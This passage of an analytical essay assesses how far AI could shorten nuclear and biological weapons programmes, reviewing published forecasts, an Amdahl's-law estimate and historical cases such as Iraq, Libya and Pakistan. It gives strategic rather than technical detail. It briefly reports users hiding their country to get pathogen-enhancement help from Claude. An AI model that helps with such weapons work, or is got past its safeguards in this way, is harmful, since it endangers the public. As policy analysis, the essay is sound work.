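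These statements are compatible if the middle group gains the most ability from AI while the strongest states find it easiest to put to use. Helping an established nuclear power improve its warheads doesn't increase the number of nuclear states, but helping a country with competent engineers and no weapon might, and the appendix implies that such countries have something to gain from AI. The survey is therefore better evidence that AI will do little for novices than that it will do little for every proliferator without a weapon.

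### Capability and intent

Bajema and Zarka also object that much of the debate considers only capability, meaning what a proliferator could do with AI's help. A threat also requires intent, meaning what the proliferator chooses to do. They note that information useful for causing biological harm has become easier to find over the past three decades, yet few non-state groups have moved from interest to action. Such groups can usually get conventional weapons more easily and control their effects better. The experts interviewed complained that risk analysts imagine unusually inventive attackers, when most non-state groups and many states stay with what they know.

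Some states have also had the means to go further than they did. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored nuclear weapons without starting a full programme, and Brazil and Argentina among those whose pursuit remained limited. He thinks the lack of a clear motive was a significant reason they stopped short, though he concedes that motivation is hard to study. Easier technology would probably have changed little for a government that saw no need for the bomb.

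An invented example shows how capability and intent combine. Suppose one group each decade makes a serious attempt at a weapon, with a one in ten chance of success. On average, one group would succeed every 100 years. If AI doubles the chance of success, that becomes one every 50 years. If the easier path also persuades a second group each decade to try, it becomes one every 25 years. Allison and Herzog have this second change in mind when they suggest that states once put off by the difficulty might reconsider.

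Intent strongly affects how many weapons programmes the world will see, but not the access lag of a proliferator that has already decided to try. Even if Bajema and Zarka are right about how rare intent is, AI could still save a determined state several years.

Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid what country they were in while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These users may not have wanted weapons, since people also hide their location to get around a company's regional restrictions, and legitimate scientists modify pathogens in their research. But if even one did, that person had already turned to AI, which Bajema and Zarka thought many proliferators might not do in the near term.

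### How long the obstacles could last

Bajema and Zarka look ahead to 2030–2035 and call the change so far evolutionary. Their view would change if robots, perhaps including humanoid ones, took over more of the hands-on work, if models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology, or if models matched or exceeded human knowledge in every field and began to advance science on their own. In that last case, they expect the need for tacit knowledge to fall faster.

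The appendix says that AI could go from making existing processes more efficient to enabling new capabilities over the next five to ten years, within the period of the forecast. The verdict that AI is an accelerator therefore applies mainly to AI at the time of the study, and much less to AI in 2035.

Models have improved since then, but unevenly. Kapoor and colleagues say AI has progressed rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the gap between these and open-ended tasks is widening. When they tested whether leading AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

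A weapons programme involves both checkable and open-ended tasks. Engineers can check whether a simulated part meets its specification, but finding out why an entire plant performs badly is open-ended. If AI remains much better at checkable tasks, it will mainly help teams that can already do the open-ended ones, as most of the surveyed specialists expected. If it becomes good at both, less experienced teams stand to gain much more.

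Robots could weaken the barrier of manual skill. Olvera reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts interviewed for the essay expected general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI trained on thousands of experiments, to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. Olvera gives no date. Pharmaceutical companies and well-funded laboratories already run automated systems, but experts have to recalibrate them for each new workflow, which a group without experts couldn't do.

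## The published forecasts in numbers

A few researchers have tried to estimate AI's effect in numbers rather than in words such as "marginal" and "incremental", which leave a lot of room for interpretation. The numerical estimates are no more certain than the verbal ones, but a reader can trace them back to their assumptions and see how changing an assumption affects the result.

The most detailed example is a mathematical model that Allison and Herzog built to go with their argument about knowledge substitution. It covers only nuclear weapons and treats proliferation as a race between technology that helps a state hide a weapons programme and technology that helps others find it.

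### A race between hiding and finding

The model gives each side a score. P(t) is how well a proliferator can evade detection in year t, and D(t) is how well the rest of the world can detect it. The difference between them is the Relative Advantage Index, or RAI:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

When the index is positive, a secret programme is more likely to stay secret. Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 for 2025, so the index starts at −30, which reflects the common view that detection is currently well ahead. The scores have no units, and Allison and Herzog care more about the gap between them and how fast it changes than about either score.

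P follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. It rises quickly at first and levels off as it approaches a ceiling:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate is g, and the ceiling of 120 represents the limits that materials and physics would place on a programme even with superb AI help. Detection improves in steps because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis, as when they gave inspectors wider powers after Iraq's programme was discovered in 1991. In the basic version of the model, D rises from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7.

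Another S-curve converts the index into the chance that somebody detects a secret programme:

Chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detection is close to 100% if detection is far ahead of proliferation, and about 50% if the two are level. It never drops below 10%, however far ahead proliferators get, because a secret can always come out.

The last ingredient is how often states try. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every 20 years. Multiplying that rate by the chance of evading detection, and adding up the result over a decade, gives R(10), the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years:

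R(10) = ∫ 0.05 × (1 − chance of detection) dt, from year 0 to year 10

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one undetected attempt is then 1 − e^(−R(10)). Allison and Herzog acknowledge that real decisions to build nuclear weapons are not independent.

### Slow, faster and very fast AI

Allison and Herzog work through their slowest case by hand. This is the graduate-student scenario, which they call "Limited AI". The growth rate is 0.23, and detection stands at 55 between years 3 and 7. Proliferators catch up when P also reaches 55:

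120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55, which gives t ≈ 6.3 years

Detection rises to 59 in year 7, but P has already reached 60 by then, so proliferators stay ahead. R(10) is 0.17, which gives a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade. Almost all of that risk falls in the last four years.

R(10) rises to 0.26 with a growth rate of 0.33 ("Disruptive AI") and to 0.40 with a rate of 1.19 ("Transformative AI"). An R(10) of 0.40 corresponds to a 33% chance of at least one undetected attempt.

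These results assume a constant attempt rate. Allison and Herzog also model a version in which success leads more states to try. Once proliferators lead by about 40 points, the attempt rate rises from 0.05 a year towards a maximum of 0.20. This barely affects the slow case, but it raises R(10) to 0.36 in the middle case and to 1.44 in the fastest, where the chance of at least one undetected attempt becomes 76%.

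Finally, they test a detection "moonshot", a programme of three large upgrades that take D to 62 in year 1, 72 in year 3 and 82 in year 6. The upgrades also make the chance of detection respond more sharply to the index.

| | Slow AI | Faster AI | Very fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate g | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.19 |
| Year proliferators overtake detectors | 6.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| R(10) | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
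| R(10) if success tempts more states | 0.17 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Year of overtaking, with large detection upgrades | 10.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| R(10) with large detection upgrades | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| R(10) with upgrades and more states tempted | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

Allison and Herzog give only the first overtaking date, 6.3 years; the others follow from the same formula. They conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves slowly or moderately, but not if it improves very fast. In that case they favor more effort to control the technology itself and to reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

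### What drives the results

Multiplying the number of years after proliferators overtake detectors by 0.045 reproduces the first row of R(10) figures almost exactly. Each of those years adds 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, to R(10), because proliferators' chance of staying hidden soon rises to about 90% once they are ahead. This gives 0.17 in the slow case (3.7 years), 0.25 in the middle case (5.6 years) and 0.40 in the fastest case (8.9 years). The rest of the model makes little difference. Faster AI raises the risk by letting proliferators overtake detectors sooner, and detection upgrades lower it by delaying this.

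In the model, proliferators are certain to overtake detectors eventually at any positive growth rate, because the ceiling on P is 120 and D never exceeds 59, or 82 with the upgrades. The growth rate mainly determines when this happens. The ceiling is supposed to represent physical limits, such as how much material a programme can process, but Allison and Herzog set it too high for those limits ever to keep proliferators behind. Their sensitivity tests, which use only ceilings between 100 and 140, don't change this. With a ceiling of 50, detectors would stay ahead forever, however good AI became. Someone who agrees with Choussat about the physical demands of enrichment might well choose a lower ceiling, and nothing in the model shows that this would be wrong.

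The ten-year horizon also makes the detection upgrades look more effective than they would over a longer period. Allison and Herzog write that with the upgrades, proliferators never catch up under slow AI, and they give the time of overtaking as infinite. By their formula, P passes 82 after about 10.3 years, just outside the period they study. If the same curves ran on to year 15 with no further upgrades, R would be about 0.21, compared with 0.39 under ordinary detection. The upgrades would then have cut the risk by roughly half, instead of the 98% that Allison and Herzog report for ten years. Governments would probably upgrade again before then, but the model doesn't show that the first set of upgrades is enough on its own.

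### Borrowed growth rates and guessed odds

The growth rates come from fields other than weapons. The slow rate is a doubling every three years, which Allison and Herzog match to the spread of 3D printing and commercial satellite imagery. Satellite imagery is an odd choice because it mainly helps people looking for secret programmes. The middle rate is based on Moore's Law, the two-year doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and on the 25 months between the releases of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025. A gap between release dates isn't a doubling time, and o3 was not necessarily twice as useful as GPT-4 for hiding a centrifuge plant. The fastest rate comes from a trend of some AI abilities doubling every seven months. Applied to P, it raises a proliferator's score from 20 to 105 in three years.

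Allison and Herzog had little choice but to borrow their three rates, since nobody has data on how AI changes a state's ability to conceal a nuclear programme. The rates are reasonable for comparing slow progress with fast progress, but they don't show which one is closest to what AI is doing for proliferators now. AI's performance on software tasks can double without making it any easier to hide a building, its power supply or a purchase of parts.

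The assumed attempt rate of 0.05 a year has more historical support. Allison and Herzog count about ten technologically advanced members of the NPT that know how to produce fissile material but have not built weapons, and give each a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme. They then compare the total with the four secret programmes uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, which give a rate of 0.11 a year. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, gives 0.06. That is close to the assumed rate, but it rests on two cases and excludes any programmes that were never found. The ten states in the first calculation also need AI's expertise least, because they already know how to produce fissile material.

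The version in which success tempts more states to try is even more speculative. Allison and Herzog say that its settings are based on "plausibility rather than precedent", and that it represents two or three additional states that might start secret programmes. But to add 0.15 attempts a year, two or three states would each need a 5% to 7.5% annual chance of trying, at least ten times the chance used in the model for each of the original ten. A frightened government with a hostile neighbour might be that likely to try. Still, almost all of the jump from 0.40 to 1.44 comes from this assumption about motives rather than from AI's help to engineers.

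Allison and Herzog say they chose the steepness of the detection curve to match the aim of international inspectors, who try to detect large diversions of nuclear material about 90% of the time. But the formula gives 90% only when detectors lead by about 5 points. At the starting lead of 30 points, a secret programme has less than a one in 100,000 chance of evading detection. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of how inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme until 1991.

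They also assume that when the two sides are level, the chance of detection is roughly 50%. They call this logical, but accept that future research should try to establish the true value. The forecasts depend heavily on it. In one of the alternatives plotted in an appendix, the chance of detection falls to 50% only when proliferators lead by 50 points. After ten years, their lead reaches 21 points in the slow case and 42 in the middle one, so both cases would produce almost no risk under that assumption.

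### Errors in the printed model

The detection formula first appears as equation 2, with the opposite sign to equation 5, the version quoted above. An appendix repeats the sign in equation 2. With that sign, detection would become more likely as proliferators pulled ahead, the slow case would give an R(10) of about 0.32, and faster AI would lower the risk. The published results fit equation 5, so the sign in equation 2 looks like a printing error that didn't affect the calculations.

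Other discrepancies are harder to explain. With the settings that Allison and Herzog list, their equations give about 1.34 for the fastest case with more states tempted, but they report 1.44. For the middle case, the equations give about 0.42, but they report 0.36. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve R(10) if AI progress is very fast. In the formula, this change lowers a proliferator's best chance of staying hidden from 90% to 85%, which would cut R(10) by only about 6%. These discrepancies don't change the order of the scenarios, but they are a reason not to trust the second decimal place, and not to rely on the claim about minimum detection when deciding how to spend a detection budget.

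Allison and Herzog describe the index as a heuristic for organising the problem, not as a prediction, so 33% and 76% are not probabilities that a state will secretly build a bomb by 2035. The model is useful for illustrating how a capability that grows continuously can overtake one that governments improve only after a crisis, which makes an early upgrade worth more than a late one.

### Expert estimates for an epidemic

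Forecasts for biological weapons have relied more on surveys. The largest is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical prediction tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised their estimates for thirteen hypothetical advances in AI.

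The median expert forecast was a baseline risk of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists by early 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Those rates correspond to one such epidemic in about 330 years and one in about 67. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

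The experts' estimate for 2028 isn't necessarily 1.5% now that a model has matched the best virologists on a test, even though they gave that figure for a world in which this had happened. A forecaster might have chosen 1.5% in the belief that only an AI able to run a laboratory could match the best virologists. If a much more limited model then passes the test, the condition is met, but the forecaster's figure assumed a more capable AI. The early result shows that the experts underestimated how fast AI would improve at answering virology questions. They may also have overestimated how much those answers reveal about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their 2028 estimates after seeing the results of a trial with people in a real laboratory.

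Participants also considered a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert's estimate for this condition was 1.25%, slightly lower than for a high score on a test, even though it sounds much more alarming because it means that people can do the work. The two figures may differ only by chance, but they suggest that participants didn't distinguish very finely between the conditions, and neither looks like the result of a detailed calculation.

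The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. In the 1.25% scenario, their median forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their models harder to trick into giving forbidden answers and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

The risk estimates will be very hard to check. Whether the true risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, 2028 will probably pass without a large human-caused epidemic. The forecasts of AI progress were much easier to check, and most participants got them wrong.

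### Counting the people who could do it

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by the research organisation GovAI, sets out its estimates more explicitly. It considers only lone attackers and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It estimates how many people have the necessary background, how many of them could make a virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attempt would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

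Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, expert judges rate the attack plans that AI helps to produce as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that the number of people who could carry out the technical work without being stopped would then rise from about 89,000 to about 981,000, and that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody took countermeasures.

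The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newcomers are much less likely to try than trained biologists. The model uses a rate of 0.3 attempts a year per million biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, and 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates, rising to 0.06 with AI. As in Allison and Herzog's model, part of the predicted increase therefore comes from assuming that easier technology will lead more people to try. Almost nobody has ever made such an attempt, so these rates are close to guesswork, and any error in them directly affects the final estimate.

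Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk with AI is wide, from 0.15% to about 13%. The lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Their agreement is some reassurance, but it is not fully independent confirmation of the Forecasting Research Institute's result, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis and the institute helped run the survey.

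This approach shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks laboratory skill is the main barrier can dispute the 10% figure, and a trial could show who is right. Someone who thinks attacks are rare because few people want to commit them can keep that figure and change the attempt rates. The institute's single figure of 1.5% combines both judgements, so a critic can't tell which one to dispute.

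### Predictions about the first major attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) offers two invented scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack using cyber, biological or chemical means may occur. In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that a failure has already happened and ask what led to it. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and their colleagues at the Harvard research centre examined how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a terrorist attack.

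In the interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper explained that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. Casper expects that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private.

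Casper writes down predictions that could turn out to be wrong, which is good practice and rare in this debate, but the one about the type of model would be difficult to disprove. The only general-purpose models it excludes are closed ones with good safeguards, and if terrorists used one of those to kill 50 people, many observers would decide that its safeguards had been poor. For the prediction to mean much, an investigator would have to judge the safeguards by their test results from before the attack.

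A prediction about how an attack will happen can also come true whether the attack comes next year or in twenty years. Because a billion-dollar cyberattack would count, the first major event might not involve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments could learn from the Belfer predictions which mistakes to avoid, but they would learn little about how much AI weakens a chokepoint.

Some forecasts give no numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates AI's likely effects on catastrophic terrorism with phrases such as "realistic possibility", and forecasts a meaningful overall increase in expected harm. It adds that those ratings would be too low if recent research on biological weapons holds up. Such phrases avoid false precision, but they make it hard to check later whether the forecast was right.

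### What each forecast measures

The forecasts are hard to compare because they measure different things. The table also includes the survey by Bajema and Zarka and the cost estimates by Choussat and Pimpale.

| Forecast | What it measures | Horizon | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison and Herzog | Undetected attempts to build nuclear weapons | Ten years from 2025 | Mathematical model run for several scenarios | Growth rates from other technologies; secret programmes found since 1991 |
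| Forecasting Research Institute | Chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | Survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | Participants' judgement; AI results on a virology test |
| Righetti | Yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker | No fixed date; applies once AI passes two tests | Six-step calculation, with outside reviewers | Past cases, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a survey |
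| Belfer Center | How the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack may occur | The first such attack | Nine predictions and two scenarios | Current evidence on AI developers, distributors and governments |
| Bajema and Zarka | AI's effect on nuclear, biological and chemical programmes, in words | 2030–2035 | Survey, interviews and workshop | Opinions of weapons specialists |
| Choussat | Cost of AI that can give expert advice across the sciences | The 2030s | Extrapolation | Past trends in the cost of computing |
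| Pimpale | Cost of developing and making military hardware | Mid-2030s | Extrapolation | Accounts of two rocket companies |

None of these forecasts estimates the access lag. Allison and Herzog come closest in subject, but P measures how well a state can hide, and their model has no term for how long a weapon takes to build or for the chance that the builders fail. In the model, every undetected attempt succeeds. If AI cut the time needed to master centrifuges from twelve years to two without making the work easier to hide, the model's results would not change.

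The epidemic forecasts have a similar gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a disaster is, which depends on motives, safeguards and public health as well as on skill. Its later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also asked about outcomes, including catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Righetti does estimate how many people could make a virus, which is evidence about how far the skill barrier might fall. But the estimate covers only one level of AI ability and doesn't show how long any of those people would need.

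Choussat and Pimpale forecast costs, which are also part of decay, but neither estimates what a weapon would cost a new proliferator. The best figures for actual times are still historical ones, such as Kemp's estimates for centrifuges. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how long the same work would have taken with AI.

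## What slows weapons programmes, and how much of it AI could speed up

How much AI could shorten a weapons programme depends on how the programme spends its time. Programmes spend some of their time acquiring knowledge, such as working out a design, learning a technique or finding out why something failed, and the rest obtaining materials, building plants, raising money and managing people. Forecasters who expect AI to make a large difference tend to assume that acquiring knowledge takes most of the time, while sceptics assume it takes much less.

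### The time AI could save

Let p be the share of a programme's time that goes on missing knowledge. Suppose AI makes that part s times faster and leaves the rest alone. Then:

New duration = old duration × (1 − p + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

A hypothetical programme would take ten years without AI. If knowledge work makes up 30% of that time (p = 0.3) and AI makes it five times faster (s = 5), those three years shrink to 0.6, the other seven stay the same, and the programme takes 7.6 years. Even infinitely fast knowledge work would only cut the total to seven years. The ceiling in Allison and Herzog's model should represent this kind of physical limit. If p is 0.7 instead, a fivefold speed-up cuts the total to 4.4 years.

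| Share of time on missing knowledge | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Unlimited speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 8.5 years | 7.6 years | 7.0 years |
| p = 0.7 | 6.5 years | 4.4 years | 3.0 years |

Doubling the speed of 70% of the work saves more time than eliminating 30% of it, so a forecaster needs to know how much of a programme AI would speed up, as well as by how much. If AI made engineers five times faster at solving problems, a ten-year programme would finish about two years early if problem-solving took up 30% of the time, and nearly six years early if it took up 70%.

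The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another. If builders put up a plant while the designers are still working, and construction takes longer, faster design saves no time. The formula also ignores the years of construction that a bad early decision can waste, which an adviser could save by steering a team away from the wrong machine. The true saving could therefore be smaller or larger than the formula gives.

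It also matters whether anyone already has the missing knowledge. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet anthrax case in which three of the five years at Stepnogorsk were spent adapting the process to the new site. If an AI adviser had made the other two years' work five times faster, the whole would still have taken 3.4 years. The staff were also looking for knowledge during the three years of adaptation, but nobody had run the process at that site before, so no adviser could simply have supplied the answers. Good advice might have reduced the number of experiments, but the staff would still have had to wait for the results. Brent and McKelvey, who think a model can put most laboratory skill into words, would presumably choose a much higher p for biology.

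### The odds of finishing

Many programmes never finish, so they have no duration to shorten. For these, AI matters if it makes success more likely.

Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 60% chance of working, and all five have to work. The chance of finishing is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If AI raises two of the steps, say reading and planning, to 90%, the chance more than doubles to 0.6³ × 0.9², or about 17%, but the project still fails more than four times in five. Raising all five steps to 90% would bring the chance to 59%, so AI helps far more if it improves every step than if it improves only reading and planning.

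A single step that is very unlikely to succeed can cancel most of the benefit of AI's help. If one of the three steps that AI doesn't improve has a 2% chance of success instead of 60%, AI raises the overall chance from about 0.3% to 0.6%.

These figures assume one try at each step. A small group may get only one, because it has little money and few people, and a failure can kill its members or bring the police. A state can usually try again. If each try takes a year, a step with a 60% chance of success takes 1.7 years on average, and a step with a 90% chance takes 1.1 years. Five steps at 60% then take 8.3 years, and raising two of them to 90% cuts this to 7.2. The same help doubles a small group's odds of success, so small groups may gain mostly in odds, while states that keep trying mostly save time.

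Weak states are somewhere in between. They can afford to repeat a failed step, but many have given up before succeeding.

### Small teams that built centrifuges

No historian has measured p, but the history of nuclear programmes gives some idea of it. Kemp's work suggests that missing knowledge need not delay a competent state for long, at least with centrifuges. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

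Given his two-year average for home-grown centrifuges, even an AI that produced a working design instantly would save such a team only about two years. The team would still have to build and run the plant.

Pakistan, which took six years with Khan's stolen plans, had more to gain from good advice. Montgomery notes that Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. To adopt it, Pakistan had to give up its plans for a simpler machine and redesign its enrichment plants. A knowledgeable adviser could have warned against this and might have saved up to four years. But Khan worked with little or no oversight, and he would probably have rejected advice to drop his own plans.

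Iran recognised that the centrifuge from Khan's network was a poor design, but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Because Iran had trouble acting on what it already knew, an AI model that identified the same flaw would not have helped.

Kemp thinks one part of the work, knowing how to run a research and development programme, is still hard. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions held them back. He expects this to remain an important barrier, but only for a small subset of future proliferators.

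### Why later programmes took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks bad management has been much more common than that. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), he counts seven states that launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, after an average of about 17 years. Six had failed, and Iran's project was unresolved.

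Nuclear weapons projects slowed down even as nuclear science spread, which suggests that missing knowledge was not the main obstacle. Hymans argues that they slowed mainly because the later states were badly run. Their leaders tried to get results through fear and greed, which alienated the scientists and encouraged them to avoid responsibility. He doubts that the NPT can explain the slowdown on its own, because governments enforced it seriously only from the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. He also doesn't think money was decisive, since China built a bomb while it was desperately poor, and Iraq and Libya failed despite spending vast sums.

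His best example is from Iraq in 1987. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush that followed, a costly part cracked on its first test run. Better technical advice would not have prevented this, because Obeidi already knew the deadline was unrealistic.

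China's programme had a more capable manager, General Nie Rongzhen. According to the Carnegie Endowment's (2013) review of Hymans's work, Nie was free to draw on his staff's nationalism and professionalism, and China tested a weapon after about five years. Hymans credits Nie with shielding the scientists from much of the political interference under Mao.

In the 1990s, most official American and Israeli estimates had Iran acquiring nuclear weapons by 2000. Officials then moved the date to 2005, 2010 and 2015, but Iran had not acquired them by any of those dates. Drawing on his findings, Hymans blames forecasters for looking at a state's technology and ignoring how well it manages its scientists. A forecast that adds AI to a list of a state's equipment could make the same mistake.

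Comparing early and late projects doesn't isolate the effect of management, because the early ones were mostly in industrial states and the late ones mostly in developing states. The 17-year average also rests on only three successes.

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) discusses *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the book behind the essay. Reviewer Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam mostly left his nuclear scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, and they still made little progress. Kampani blames a shortage of technical staff, weak industry and the chief scientist, who kept teams from sharing information and insisted on an alternative to a proven method. With good advice, Iraq's scientists could have challenged his choice of method and perhaps made up for some of the missing staff, but advice could not have strengthened the country's industry.

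Kampani also asks why Iraq succeeded with chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles under the same regime. Bad management can't be the whole explanation if it ruined one programme and not the others. Perhaps a nuclear programme has more parts that depend on one another, so the same mismanagement does more damage. Hymans agrees in his reply that researchers should compare technologies as well as countries. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, accepts that management matters but says the case studies don't show how much it matters compared with other causes. Hymans agrees that researchers need to measure this, so his work can't supply a value for p.

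Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp counted countries that built centrifuges, many of which, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon, while Hymans counted only countries that tried to build a bomb. Centrifuges may have become easy for most states to build, while the few states that still want nuclear weapons may be unusually badly run.

The two averages suggest a very rough figure for a competent state. If designing a centrifuge took two years of a seven-year programme, p would be about 0.3, and a fivefold speed-up of that work would cut the programme to 5.4 years. This is only an illustration, because the averages come from different groups of countries. Designing the weapon is also knowledge work, which would make p higher. For the states that took 17 years, AI could recover little of the extra decade if Hymans is right about management, but more if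 Kampani is right that these states were short of skilled people.

### Iraq and Libya from the inside

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who reconstructed the Iraqi and Libyan programmes from documents and interviews, also blames weak institutions. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, she says that Saddam fragmented Iraq's state to concentrate power in his own hands, while Muammar Gaddafi dismantled Libya's. The damage was worse in Libya.

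In Iraq, competing agencies blamed one another for delays, and scientists spent days in meetings doing the same. War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, also by Braut-Hegghammer, recounts how the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they had to explain the delay, they blamed an agency that Kamel ran, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the whole programme.

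Hymans thinks Kamel wrecked the programme, but Braut-Hegghammer thinks that it was beginning to make progress after a reorganisation, and that Kamel bought useful equipment abroad, defying Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help. She thinks Iraq would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990 and brought on the Gulf War.

If she is right, a modest saving of time could have let Iraq finish a weapon before the war began in January 1991. Suppose its dedicated weapons project, which began in mid-1981, would otherwise have finished in mid-1995. To finish before the war, Iraq would have had to cut 14 years to 9.5, which would have required a p of about 0.4 with a fivefold speed-up. If Hymans is right that the programme had already broken down internally, even a much larger p might not have helped.

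Libya never came close to building a nuclear weapon. It tried throughout the 1980s to produce centrifuges and made no progress. It had so few scientists that it could not dismiss those who failed to turn up, and some of the Egyptians it hired went on strike during a conflict between the two countries in 1977. Equipment broke and nobody knew how to fix it. Staff left other equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. Hymans reports that inspectors who arrived after Gaddafi gave up the programme found much of the material from Khan's network still in its crates.

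AI could have helped with some of this, for example by diagnosing a broken instrument in a laboratory where nobody else could. But it could not have steadied the electricity supply, trained a generation of engineers or made people come to work. In terms of the five-step example, several of Libya's steps had very low odds of success, and advice would have improved only some of those odds.

AI might also improve management by helping leaders understand what their scientists are doing. Neither Saddam nor Gaddafi understood nuclear science, and their scientists told them only part of the truth. Hymans describes a worse case in Argentina, where Juan Perón put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of the nuclear programme and announced in 1951 that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Perón learned from ridicule abroad that the claim was false. Today a leader could ask an AI model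 whether such a claim was plausible. The model would be less useful if scientists left bad news out of their reports. A leader who felt better informed might also interfere more, which Hymans thinks ruins programmes.

### When foreign experts gave the advice

Foreign help is the closest historical test of what good advice can do for a nuclear programme. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) identifies twelve states that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" between 1945 and 2000, meaning help with weapon design, help building plants to make fissile material, or significant amounts of the material itself. Of these states, Israel, China and Pakistan had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

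Kroenig compared states that had nuclear weapons programmes, allowing for differences in wealth, industry, security and type of government. In any given year, those that had received help were more than four times as likely to acquire the bomb as those that had not. The sample had only 18 countries, and his standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.1 to 17 times. Industrial capacity, which he defined by steel production and electricity supply, had a much larger estimated effect, about 26 times.

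These results are evidence that outside help sometimes works. But they probably overstate what advice alone can do, because the suppliers also provided plants, components and material. France built a reactor and a plutonium plant for Israel, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. Israel still needed about nine years to get from a small research reactor in 1958 to its first weapon in 1967. Chinese technicians helped Pakistan in person, which a chatbot cannot do, and stayed until the enrichment plant they had helped with was fully operational.

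Kroenig estimated the average effect of foreign help, whereas Hymans argues that well-managed projects gain a lot from it and badly managed ones gain much less or even end up worse off. In his reply to the reviewers, Hymans cites statistical work by Montgomery that supports this. China and Libya fit the pattern. AI advice may likewise do most for states that already know how to run a programme.

### Aum Shinrikyo

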